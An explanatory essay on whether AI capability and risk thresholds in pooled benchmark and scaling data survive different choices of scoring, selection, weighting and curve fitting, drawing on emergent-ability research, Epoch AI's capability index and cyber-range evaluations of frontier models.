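# Are capability and risk thresholds in aggregated AI benchmark and scaling data robust to data selection?

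## What a threshold claim is, and what it means for one to be robust

A threshold claim is a statement that something about AI changes, or crosses a limit, at an identifiable point in scale, time, score or computing power. Researchers make such claims when a large language model succeeds at a task that every smaller model failed, or when progress seems to speed up after a certain date. Companies and governments make them when they judge that a model is capable enough, or large enough, to need special precautions. The evidence is usually a pool of results from many models and tests. Analysts choose which models and tests to include, how to score the answers and how to combine the scores. A threshold claim is robust if it would still hold under different choices that are equally well justified.

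### Why anyone pools the results

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI models, with a rule for marking the answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists some common ones in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. They include SWE-bench, in which a model must fix real problems in software projects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. A model's score is normally the share of tasks it gets right.

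A single benchmark can only distinguish between models within a limited range of ability. Models below that range all score about 0%, or about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, because guessing earns that much. Models above it all score about 100%. A benchmark is saturated once the best models score near the maximum, and most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025). Researchers then write a harder test, but few people run the old models on the new test or the new models on the old one, so models from different years seldom have a test in common.

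Ho and colleagues dealt with both difficulties by fitting one statistical model to around 40 benchmarks and 200 AI models. It gives each AI model a number for its capability, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty and another for how quickly scores on it rise with capability. Two AI models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if each shares a benchmark with some third model. The result is an aggregated index. The research group Epoch AI maintains a public index built this way, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126 points, GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150, and Claude Fable 5 of June 2026 scores 162. All three were frontier models, meaning that they were among the most capable of their day.

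Charts usually plot an index of this kind against time. A scaling curve instead plots performance against model size or training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (written in FLOP) used in training. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls smoothly and predictably as models grow. Scores on particular tasks often change much less regularly, and the oldest kind of threshold claim about language models is based on this irregularity.

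### Four things that people call thresholds

One kind of threshold claim is that a score rises suddenly from one model size to the next. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. Multi-step reasoning is a standard example, where scores stay at chance up to some scale and then climb well above it. Such a claim would be weakened if models of intermediate size got intermediate scores, or if scoring the same models' answers by a finer rule showed steady improvement. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a result of the second kind by Schaeffer and colleagues (2023): the jumps appear when scoring accepts only exact answers, but the probability that the models give to the right text shows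 no such jump.

A threshold claim can also describe a change of slope, which doesn't require any single model to stand out. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected straight lines to the best ECI score at each date, and the fit was closest when the lines met on 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, a slope ratio of 1.85. The claim would be false if one straight line described the same models just as well, or if the bend disappeared when a few models were removed from the data.

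Jumps and changes of slope are easy to confuse, and that may have happened here. The first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, came out in September 2024, five months after the fitted breakpoint. A later report, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found that reasoning models brought both a one-off rise in scores and a trend two to three times as steep. The earlier fit required its two lines to meet, so it could not represent a one-off rise, and a rise in September could well have shifted the fitted bend earlier.

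Safety policies contain another kind of threshold. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when told only the goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its coming model Astra would reach this level, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did reach it, which obliged the company to apply stronger safeguards during development and before release.

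The threshold had not changed, but there was more evidence. In sessions led by experts, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser's sandbox and had gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account, using flaws it found itself. The verdict would be weaker if, for example, people had steered the crucial steps or the flaws were in the training data. Because of the second possibility, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Repeated failure on other well-protected systems would also count against the verdict, because the definition requires success in "many" of them.

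An outside test shows how awkward it can be to apply a score to a definition like this. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in a suite built on real software and hardware, against 17% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved an "Elite" one. The gain is large, but OpenAI's definition has no "Elite" tier, so the failures neither refute nor confirm the verdict until someone argues that "hardened" ought to mean Elite. The tiers are also a little odd, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, of which it solved 14%.

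Some laws set thresholds on an input, usually training compute, rather than on test scores. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set one at 10^25 FLOP. Developers often do not publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it, commonly by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and the number of training tokens (pieces of text). Epoch AI used this method to judge that OpenAI's o4-mini probably fell below 10^25 FLOP. It guessed that the model uses 10 to 30 billion parameters at a time. At 30 billion, training would have needed about 55 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, since 6 × 30 billion × 55 trillion is 9.9 × 10^24. Epoch AI thought that was an implausible amount of text for such a small model. OpenAI's training records, or good evidence that the model is much larger, could show the estimate to be wrong.

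Jumps and changes of slope are empirical patterns in models' behaviour. Such a pattern is robust if it still appears after reasonable changes to the data or method. Policy limits and legal cut-offs are thresholds that people set, and nothing need happen to a model's abilities at, for example, 10^25 FLOP. A model's position relative to one of these thresholds is robust if every reasonable way of measuring puts the model on the same side, which depends heavily on how close the model is to the threshold.

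The same estimate can therefore be precise enough to support one claim but not another. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that benchmark scores at the AI company Anthropic had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The claim that growth is faster than before holds across the entire interval. But Anthropic has also committed to extra precautions once AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* The estimate does not settle whether that threshold has been crossed, because a factor of two lies well inside the interval.

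### Robust, precise and valid

A conclusion is robust if it stays the same under every reasonable choice of data, coding, weighting and model. People often use "robust" loosely for any result they trust, but robustness is different from precision and validity. A result is precise if its error bars are narrow, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. For a safety question, a valid result measures the ability that could do harm, or something that tracks it closely.

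The ECI acceleration is fairly robust but imprecise. Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways (for instance, keeping only record-breaking models, or only the main numbered releases of three companies) and reached the same broad conclusion each time. But several differently shaped curves fitted almost equally well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The same is true of the earlier analysis. Its 90% interval for the slope ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, which is wide but entirely above 1, and its interval for the date of the bend covers 17 months.

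Error bars can also leave out uncertainty about the choice of method. Epoch AI obtained that interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of models from its own list and redoing the fit. The interval therefore reflects chance variation in which models were on the list, but not the decisions to track only the best score at each date and to fit two straight lines, since those were the same in every repetition. Even if the interval is very narrow, a different and equally sensible method could give a very different number.

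Pretraining loss is the best current example of a measure that is precise without being valid. It is a model's prediction error before the later stages of training that teach it to reason and carry out tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it in November 2026 as a yardstick for limits that all developers would share. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with figures that IT之家 reported in December in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, and o3 has 0.902. On the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, they score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them, 0.876, but an AECI of only 137, so a limit on loss would have applied to it before the more capable o3. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, can greatly raise ability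 without changing pretraining loss, however precisely the loss is measured. The precision is also limited. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the figure varies with the training data and with how a developer splits text into tokens, which makes comparison between companies hard.

The expert sessions with Astra are closer to the opposite case. Breaking into a hardened browser is very nearly what OpenAI's definition describes, so the evidence is about as valid as such evidence gets. But a handful of successes doesn't give a good estimate of how likely the model is to succeed on the next target. I expect this trade-off to recur. The Frontier Model Forum notes that automated benchmarks are quick but often give an incomplete picture, while expert-led tests take longer and need people but can probe complicated situations more deeply.

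A result can also lack validity even if it is otherwise sound. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and where developers have concentrated their training. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems and called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models and might have missed one. It is therefore safer to claim that scores in programming and mathematics sped up than that AI as a whole did. METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time, has a similar weakness. Most of its tasks are software tasks with success criteria that a program can check, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that performance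 drops substantially when the grading considers the work as a whole.

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal units. On a scale with equal units, every point represents the same amount of ability, as every degree Celsius represents the same amount of heat. Claims that progress has doubled, or that one model was a big leap, require such a scale. If Lewis is right, the objection weakens some threshold claims more than others, because a slope ratio depends on equal units while a statement that one model outperforms another does not.

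### The choices that can move a threshold

Five kinds of choice come up often. Scoring is the rule that turns an answer into a mark, and the dispute over emergent abilities depends on it. Coding is how a raw result or a model is turned into a data point. For example, in its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI counted every model up to GPT-4.5 as "non-reasoning", apart from seven named exceptions, and every later model as "reasoning". Under this coding, the two trends rise by 6 and 14 points a year, a ratio of about 2.3, compared with 1.85 from the fit with a breakpoint.

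Weighting is how much each result counts, and analysts sometimes set it unintentionally. If every release is one data point, a period with many releases affects the trend more than a period with few. Curve shape is the family of curves the analyst allows. Epoch AI tried eight shapes, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

Selection, the choice of which models and tests to include, can be the most drastic of the five. A frontier-only filter, which keeps only the models that beat every earlier one, cut the 149 models in Epoch AI's breakpoint analysis to 17. Models that outsiders never see may matter as much as those a filter removes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that, from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at the model called Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress.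 He writes that the data no longer allow that reading once the company's unreleased models are included.

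## Sudden jumps with scale: how much comes from the scoring

The idea that language models suddenly gain abilities dates from about 2022, and much of the evidence came from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks for testing them. Its 450 authors picked tasks they believed were beyond the models of the day, from mathematics to recommending films. They were largely right at first, when the best models averaged less than 20 on a scale where human experts would score close to 100, according to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024).

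Wei and colleagues collected cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes before rising. GPT-3 could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until it had 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters and 10^23 FLOP for the same arithmetic test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with around 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while models with 30 to 50 times as much compute did much better. Wei and colleagues listed 137 such abilities in all, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

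GPT-3's results on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, seemed to show how badly people could misjudge a flat curve. GPT-3 failed the test at every size, and its developers suspected its architecture was the problem and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic architecture, at 540 billion parameters. If useful abilities can appear suddenly at scale, dangerous ones might too, and tests on smaller models would give no warning.

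Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower the scale at which an ability appears, and did not claim that this scale is fixed. They also suspected that scoring contributed to the sudden jumps, because a rule that accepts only exactly correct answers could hide steady improvement. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were flat. But they thought this kind of scoring could be only part of the explanation, because multiple-choice tasks showed jumps as well.

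### How a smooth improvement becomes a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring could explain nearly all of the sudden jumps. They observed that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as the model grows. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability, p, that the model gave to the right token, so p must rise smoothly too. Suppose a task needs n tokens and an answer counts as correct only if all of them are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the model succeeds with probability p^n. As p rises smoothly, the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

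For an answer of 10 tokens, the numbers are as follows.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score | Chance that a 100-item test shows zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% | almost none |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% | almost none |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two wrong tokens per answer, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. The first step adds less than 3 points to the exact-match score, while the second adds 32. Anyone who saw only the exact-match column would think the model improved far more in the second step.

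The last column is about resolution, the smallest difference that a test can detect. A model that succeeds once in 1,024 attempts will usually get nothing right on a test of 100 items, so it appears to lack the ability entirely. The test would need about 3,000 items to have a 95% chance of recording at least one success. A test can therefore create a jump by compressing early progress into tiny differences and having too few items to detect them.

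In this formula, longer answers mainly delay the rise, although they are often said to make it steeper. The exact-match score equals e to the power of minus n times the loss per token, where n is the number of tokens in the answer. The score climbs from 1% to 50% when the loss falls to about 15% of its earlier value, however long the answer is. With a longer answer, this happens at a lower loss, and so in a larger model. How abrupt the rise looks on a chart depends on how quickly the loss on that task falls with model size, and on how many model sizes the researcher tested in that range.

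The independence assumption matters more. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that it is false and use it as an approximation. If a model gets half of its ten-token answers entirely right and half entirely wrong, p is 0.5, but the exact-match score is 50%, not the 0.1% the formula gives. The formula is much more accurate for a model whose errors are scattered than for one that has either learned a method or not.

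On multiple-choice tests, a model usually gets a mark only if it assigns its highest probability to the correct option. If that option's probability rises from 32% to 34% while that of the most likely wrong option falls from 33% to 31%, the mark goes from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses the general case as the probability that a hidden continuous score exceeds a pass mark. The average jumps if the questions are similar in difficulty, because models then start to pass many of them at about the same size, but it rises gradually if difficulty varies widely.

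### What the tests of this argument found

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested this on GPT-3, which came in four sizes through OpenAI's public interface. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. By exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped with size. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, performance improved steadily instead. When they added more test questions, every model scored above chance even by exact match. The formula predicts both results, and since the outputs in the first comparison did not change, the scoring must have produced the difference. The largest model had 175 billion parameters and the next largest 6.7 billion, so any change between those sizes would also look sudden.

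They could not query most of the other models with reported jumps, so they surveyed the published BIG-bench results. They searched for candidates using an emergence score, which divides the overall rise in performance by the typical change from one model size to the next (strictly, the square root of the median squared change). Scores of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 give an emergence score of 4, while scores of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 40 give about 57. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-bench, at most 5 showed any possible emergence. In a list that Wei had annotated by hand, over 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under two metrics, exact string match and the multiple-choice rule.

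The 92% figure alone does not show that the two metrics cause the jumps. If about 92% of all BIG-bench tasks used those metrics, the same figure would appear even if the choice of metric had no effect. The figure is stronger evidence because BIG-bench often scored the same task with several metrics, and the jumps tended not to appear under the others. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested this directly by taking the tasks on which LaMDA's score jumped under the multiple-choice rule and rescoring them with the Brier score, which made the jumps disappear. The Brier score measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

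Searching many curves for jumps also creates a selection problem. By Schaeffer and colleagues' count, BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and 10 model families, or around 88,000 combinations (they report a million, but the factors do not multiply to that). If chance alone made one combination in a thousand look emergent, searching them all would turn up about 88 examples. A list of striking curves is weak evidence of how common jumps are unless it also gives the number of curves searched.

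For their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff, such as 0.003, a sudden "ability" to reconstruct images appeared. Similarly, transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually when each character was scored separately, but seemed to jump when they had to get three right in a row. These results prove that a metric can create a jump in a steadily improving model, but not that every jump in language models arose that way. They say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities.

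### Jumps that finer scoring does not remove

One reply is that the harsh metric may be the right one. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program that fails to run is of little use even if most of its characters are correct. Edit distance also doesn't distinguish an error in the first digit of a sum from an error in the last. So a model's usefulness can change suddenly while its probabilities improve smoothly, and the sudden change may matter more to a company that sets a safety limit. The smooth metric is still better for forecasting, because it changes while the exact-match score is still zero. A claim about what people can do with a model therefore needs different evidence from a claim about a change inside it.

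A second reply is that some thresholds remain when the scoring is continuous. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested intermediate versions on 12 benchmarks, half in English and half in Chinese. Models with the same loss had roughly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2.

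Scores then climbed gradually, so these curves have a breakpoint rather than a jump. But the breakpoint is hard to explain by pass marks alone, because Du and colleagues also measured the probability the models assigned to the correct option on MMLU and C-Eval, and it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

The Brier score, by contrast, improved before the threshold, which may matter for the LaMDA result. But it improved only towards 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%. A model can reach 0.75 by becoming less confident in wrong answers, without learning any right ones. A smooth Brier curve is therefore weak evidence that a model is learning the task, unless the curve goes below 0.75. Du and colleagues reported only exact-match scores for the word problems, so the two thresholds on those problems remain open to the original objection.

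The loss account also explains why the model size at which an ability appears has varied so much. If the amount of training data is fixed, loss falls with the number of parameters N as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model gets. A loss threshold η therefore corresponds to a size threshold of N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α). With more data, a smaller model can reach the same loss. Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters, for example, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, partly because it had trained on more text. Someone who plotted only the GPT-3 family would put the threshold at 175 billion parameters, and adding one better-trained family would lower it substantially.

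The figure of 2.2 is also specific to the training text and tokens that Du and colleagues used, and to models that have had only pretraining.

Removing a harsh pass mark from the scoring does not guarantee a curve that one can extrapolate. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) pooled existing data on how task performance changes with scale and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experimental setup could change the trend completely. The other 61% were not necessarily jumps, since a trend can also be noisy, flat or downward.

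### Chance differences between training runs

A scaling curve usually has one training run at each size because large runs are expensive. But two runs of the same size can turn out differently, because each starts from random parameter values and uses its data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition with 200 seeds at each size. The training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher with one run per size could see a jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

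The split remained when Zhao and colleagues used the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, so it wasn't an artefact of exact-match scoring. Some runs succeeded as soon as the network had three layers, or two attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens) per layer, well before most runs did. The skill therefore became possible at a smaller size than the one where the visible jump appeared. There was a real threshold in this experiment, but a curve drawn from single runs would probably have put it in the wrong place.

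They found something similar with MMLU. They made 80 copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, randomly reset the top layer of each, and continued training them on news articles mixed with 10% exam questions. Some of the resulting models scored close to 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they had not learned to answer in the required format. The rest scored at least 25%. The losses also fell into two groups, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that they formed a single group (p < 0.001). When they repeated the procedure with a model three times the size, all the runs scored around chance or better. Part of an apparent jump in knowledge on such a test may therefore come from models learning to reply with a letter.

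Averaging over runs helps, but the average can also mislead. On a grammar task, three-layer networks all scored around 70% because they followed no rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some consistently followed the wrong rule and scored 0%. Depending on the seed, doubling the depth could therefore appear to raise the score to 100% or lower it to 0%, and hardly any six-layer network would score near the mean. It is more informative to report the share of runs that succeed and, separately, how well the successful ones do.

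These were small networks, and the exam experiment retrained only part way from an existing model, so the results cannot show how often frontier models would split, and few people could afford to test this. But *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that capabilities also appear at random across seeds, and at random points during training, in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Altering the activity of a few attention heads could bring out a capability before it appeared naturally. This is better evidence of a real internal change than any score, because it identifies a part of the model that the capability depends on.

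The overall pretraining loss of such models still falls smoothly. One explanation, which Michaud and colleagues call the quantization model, is that a language model learns many skills abruptly but at different times, so thousands of small jumps add up to what looks like a smooth curve. If so, a smooth curve in pooled data is not evidence against jumps in individual skills. An index of many benchmarks could rise steadily while one dangerous skill went from absent to reliable between two models.

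By late 2026, few of the original positions survive unchanged. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported emergent abilities but not all. Researchers have since seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations during a single training run. It is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a jump persists with a different metric, test subset and prompt, and whether there is a mechanism behind it. Most of the 2022 examples had passed none of these checks when they became famous, though several might have passed some if tested.

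### A network test that no model passed, and then two always did

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, produced a jump of this kind in December 2026. The test, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while the two newer models solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further run cut short by a technical fault, and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

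This jump could be another effect of pass-or-fail scoring, because taking over a network requires many steps, and small gains in reliability at each step can add up to a large gain in completed runs. The small number of runs also leaves the true success rates uncertain. At the 95% level, twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, and twelve straight failures would be compatible with a rate as high as 22%. But even a rise from 22% to 78% would require more than a slight improvement, because if the steps are independent, the failure rate per step must fall about sixfold, however many steps there are. Alternatively, one or two obstacles may have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol every time, and the Astra models could get past them, which would be closer to a new ability. AISI saw both Astra models carry out original security research, which no model had done in its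 earlier network tests. That fits the second explanation but does not rule out the first.

Partial-progress scores would help to separate the two, as an earlier AISI test shows. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a weakly defended network, divided into 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished. If only completed runs count, the ability went from absent to present. But Opus 4.6 already completed 16 steps on average, half the total, and Mythos Preview averaged 22, a sizeable gain.

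Ten runs are also too few to show that Opus 4.6 could not finish. If all the steps were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about one run in five, but would still fail all ten runs about 9% of the time. Real steps are not equally hard, and a model that always got stuck at the same place could average 16 steps with no chance of finishing. The average alone does not distinguish these cases, but knowing where each run stopped would help.

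Step counts are harder to define for Zero Energy because it has no planned route. Evaluators would need milestones that any successful route must pass. Time and cost already give some of the missing detail at the top of the scale, where the two Astra models can no longer be distinguished by pass rate. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which makes the newer model nearly three times as fast.

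The token limit also affects the score. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Under the 50 million limit that AISI had used for some earlier security tests, at least half of those runs would have counted as failures unless the model had used fewer tokens. In a separate study, AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes both the measured ability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress. A model that fails a task may therefore only need a longer run.

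AISI described the Astra results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because a better setup or a larger budget might reveal more, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. But other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, there was no security team to respond, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is therefore good evidence of a large difference between those models under these conditions, but weaker evidence about the point at which models would begin to succeed from outside the network. AISI plans to test starting positions both outside and inside the network in the next version.

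## Finding a bend in a trend

A change of slope shows only across several models, unlike a jump such as the one on Zero Energy, which lies between two neighbouring models. The analyst has to estimate both when the slope changed and by how much. The usual method is to fit a straight line and a bent line to the same scores, then check whether the bent line fits better by enough to justify its extra complexity.

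### One line or two

The straight line describes the score y at time t as

y = a + b·t + error

where b is the slope. The method of least squares picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared errors (RSS) as small as possible. The bent line adds one term:

y = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − τ) + error

Here τ is the breakpoint. The new term is zero until τ and then grows steadily, so the slope is b before the breakpoint and b + d after it. The slope ratio is (b + d)/b. The analyst tries many values of τ, fits the other three numbers each time, and keeps the τ with the smallest RSS.

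The bent line can never fit worse than the straight one, because setting d to zero turns it back into a straight line. A fair comparison therefore has to charge for the extra freedom. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this with the formula

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

where n is the number of models and k the number of fitted parameters. The lower value wins. A bend costs two more parameters, d and τ, so it wins only if it shrinks the RSS to less than n^(−2/n) of its straight-line value. With six models, the squared error has to fall by at least 45%. With 17, the number left in Epoch AI's filtered breakpoint analysis, a fall of 28% is enough.

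The other approach is to test each curve on data that wasn't used to fit it. Epoch AI did this in its 2026 study with an expanding window. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, predicted all the later ones, then added one more model to the fitting data and repeated. It chose in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each fitting window. It also checked whether dropping a single model changed which curve performed best, and treated any curve that came first in at least 5% of these reruns as a serious alternative.

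Held-out data protect against a curve that bends to fit noise, but less against hindsight in choosing which curves to test. One of Epoch AI's candidates had separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a split nobody would have proposed in June 2024, where its ECI test began. The candidate predicted later scores well, but whoever included it already knew roughly what those scores looked like.

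### Six models and one surprising score

Suppose six frontier models come out half a year apart and score 100, 105, 110, 115, 120 and 131. The first five lie on a line that rises by 10 points a year, and the sixth is 6 points above it. The estimated speedup depends on where the analyst puts the breakpoint.

| Breakpoint | Slope from that model onward | Slope ratio | Slope ratio if the two lines must meet |
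|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth model | 22 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Fourth model | 16 | 1.6 | 1.67 |
| Third model | 13.6 | 1.36 | 1.54 |

Without the sixth model, the ratio is 1 for every breakpoint, so all the evidence for a speed-up comes from that model's score. The choice of breakpoint only determines how many ordinary models are grouped with it in the later segment. The last column differs from the one before it because a joined fit also changes the early slope, to 9.4 points a year with a break at the fourth model and 8.7 with a break at the third.

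BIC does not help here. A line that bends at the fifth model passes through all six points, so its RSS is zero, the logarithm of the RSS is minus infinity, and BIC favors the bend by an infinite margin. Real scores never fit this exactly, but a milder form of the problem remains whenever the last model or two have surprising scores, because the bent line's extra parameters can let it pass through the newest point.

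A more useful question is how surprising the sixth score is. A line through the first five predicts 125. If individual models typically scatter around the trend by 2 points (one standard deviation), the forecast error has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, and a miss of 6 or more points in either direction would happen by chance about 4% of the time. If they scatter by 3 points, it would happen about 17% of the time. Whether the six scores are fairly good or rather poor evidence of a change therefore depends on the amount of scatter, which six scores are too few to estimate precisely.

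Measurement error alone can be about this large. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.2 Pro scores 155.1 on the ECI (interval 153.0 to 157.2), and the next frontier model, GPT-5.3 Codex, scores 156.2 (interval 153.7 to 159.7). The gain of about 1 point is far smaller than the width of either interval.

### A step, a bend or a curve

Even if the sixth score is not a fluke, it is consistent with several kinds of change. Scores may have jumped once by 6 points and then kept rising at the old pace. The slope may have changed permanently at the fifth model. Or the trend may have been curving upwards all along, in which case there is no breakpoint. A quadratic, the simplest smooth curve, fits all six scores to within 2 points. Only scores from more models can distinguish these possibilities.

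| What happened | Seventh model | Eighth model | Ninth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sixth score was a fluke | 130 | 135 | 140 |
| One-off step | 136 | 141 | 146 |
| Smooth quadratic curve | 139 | 149 | 160 |
| Lasting bend at the fifth model | 142 | 153 | 164 |

Distinguishing a lasting bend from a step takes at least one model released after the surprising score, and usually more. With a scatter of 2 points and a known breakpoint, the new slope of 22 would be only about two standard errors above the old slope of 10 after one later model, and nearly four after two. If the slope had risen by only half, to 15, it would take three later models to exceed two standard errors, or a year and a half at two frontier models a year.

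A bend and a smooth curve are much harder to separate. In this example, their predictions stay within 4 points of each other through the tenth model, and at the eleventh both are 186. Refitting both as new scores arrived would bring them even closer. The difference can be ignored when judging whether progress has sped up. It matters a great deal for forecasts, because a bent line continues at a constant new pace while a quadratic keeps accelerating. It also matters for explanations that tie the change to a dated event, such as the release of a new kind of model.

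A jump combined with a change in slope can fit the data as well as either one alone. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the points quite well.

### Why the best breakpoint looks better than it is

An ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst chose the breakpoint before looking at the scores. If the analyst searches for the date where the bend looks strongest, a false positive is more likely. With ten independent candidate dates, each tested at the 5% level, a straight trend would show at least one "significant" bend about 40% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the actual false-positive rate is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

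If a trend is straight, it has no breakpoint, and the usual theory cannot be used to predict how well the best candidate breakpoint should fit. The statistician Robert Davies described this problem in 1977, and the econometrician Donald Andrews published corrected critical values in 1993. When one coefficient may change and the search covers the middle 70% of a series, the test statistic must be more than twice as large to be significant as it would for a date fixed in advance.

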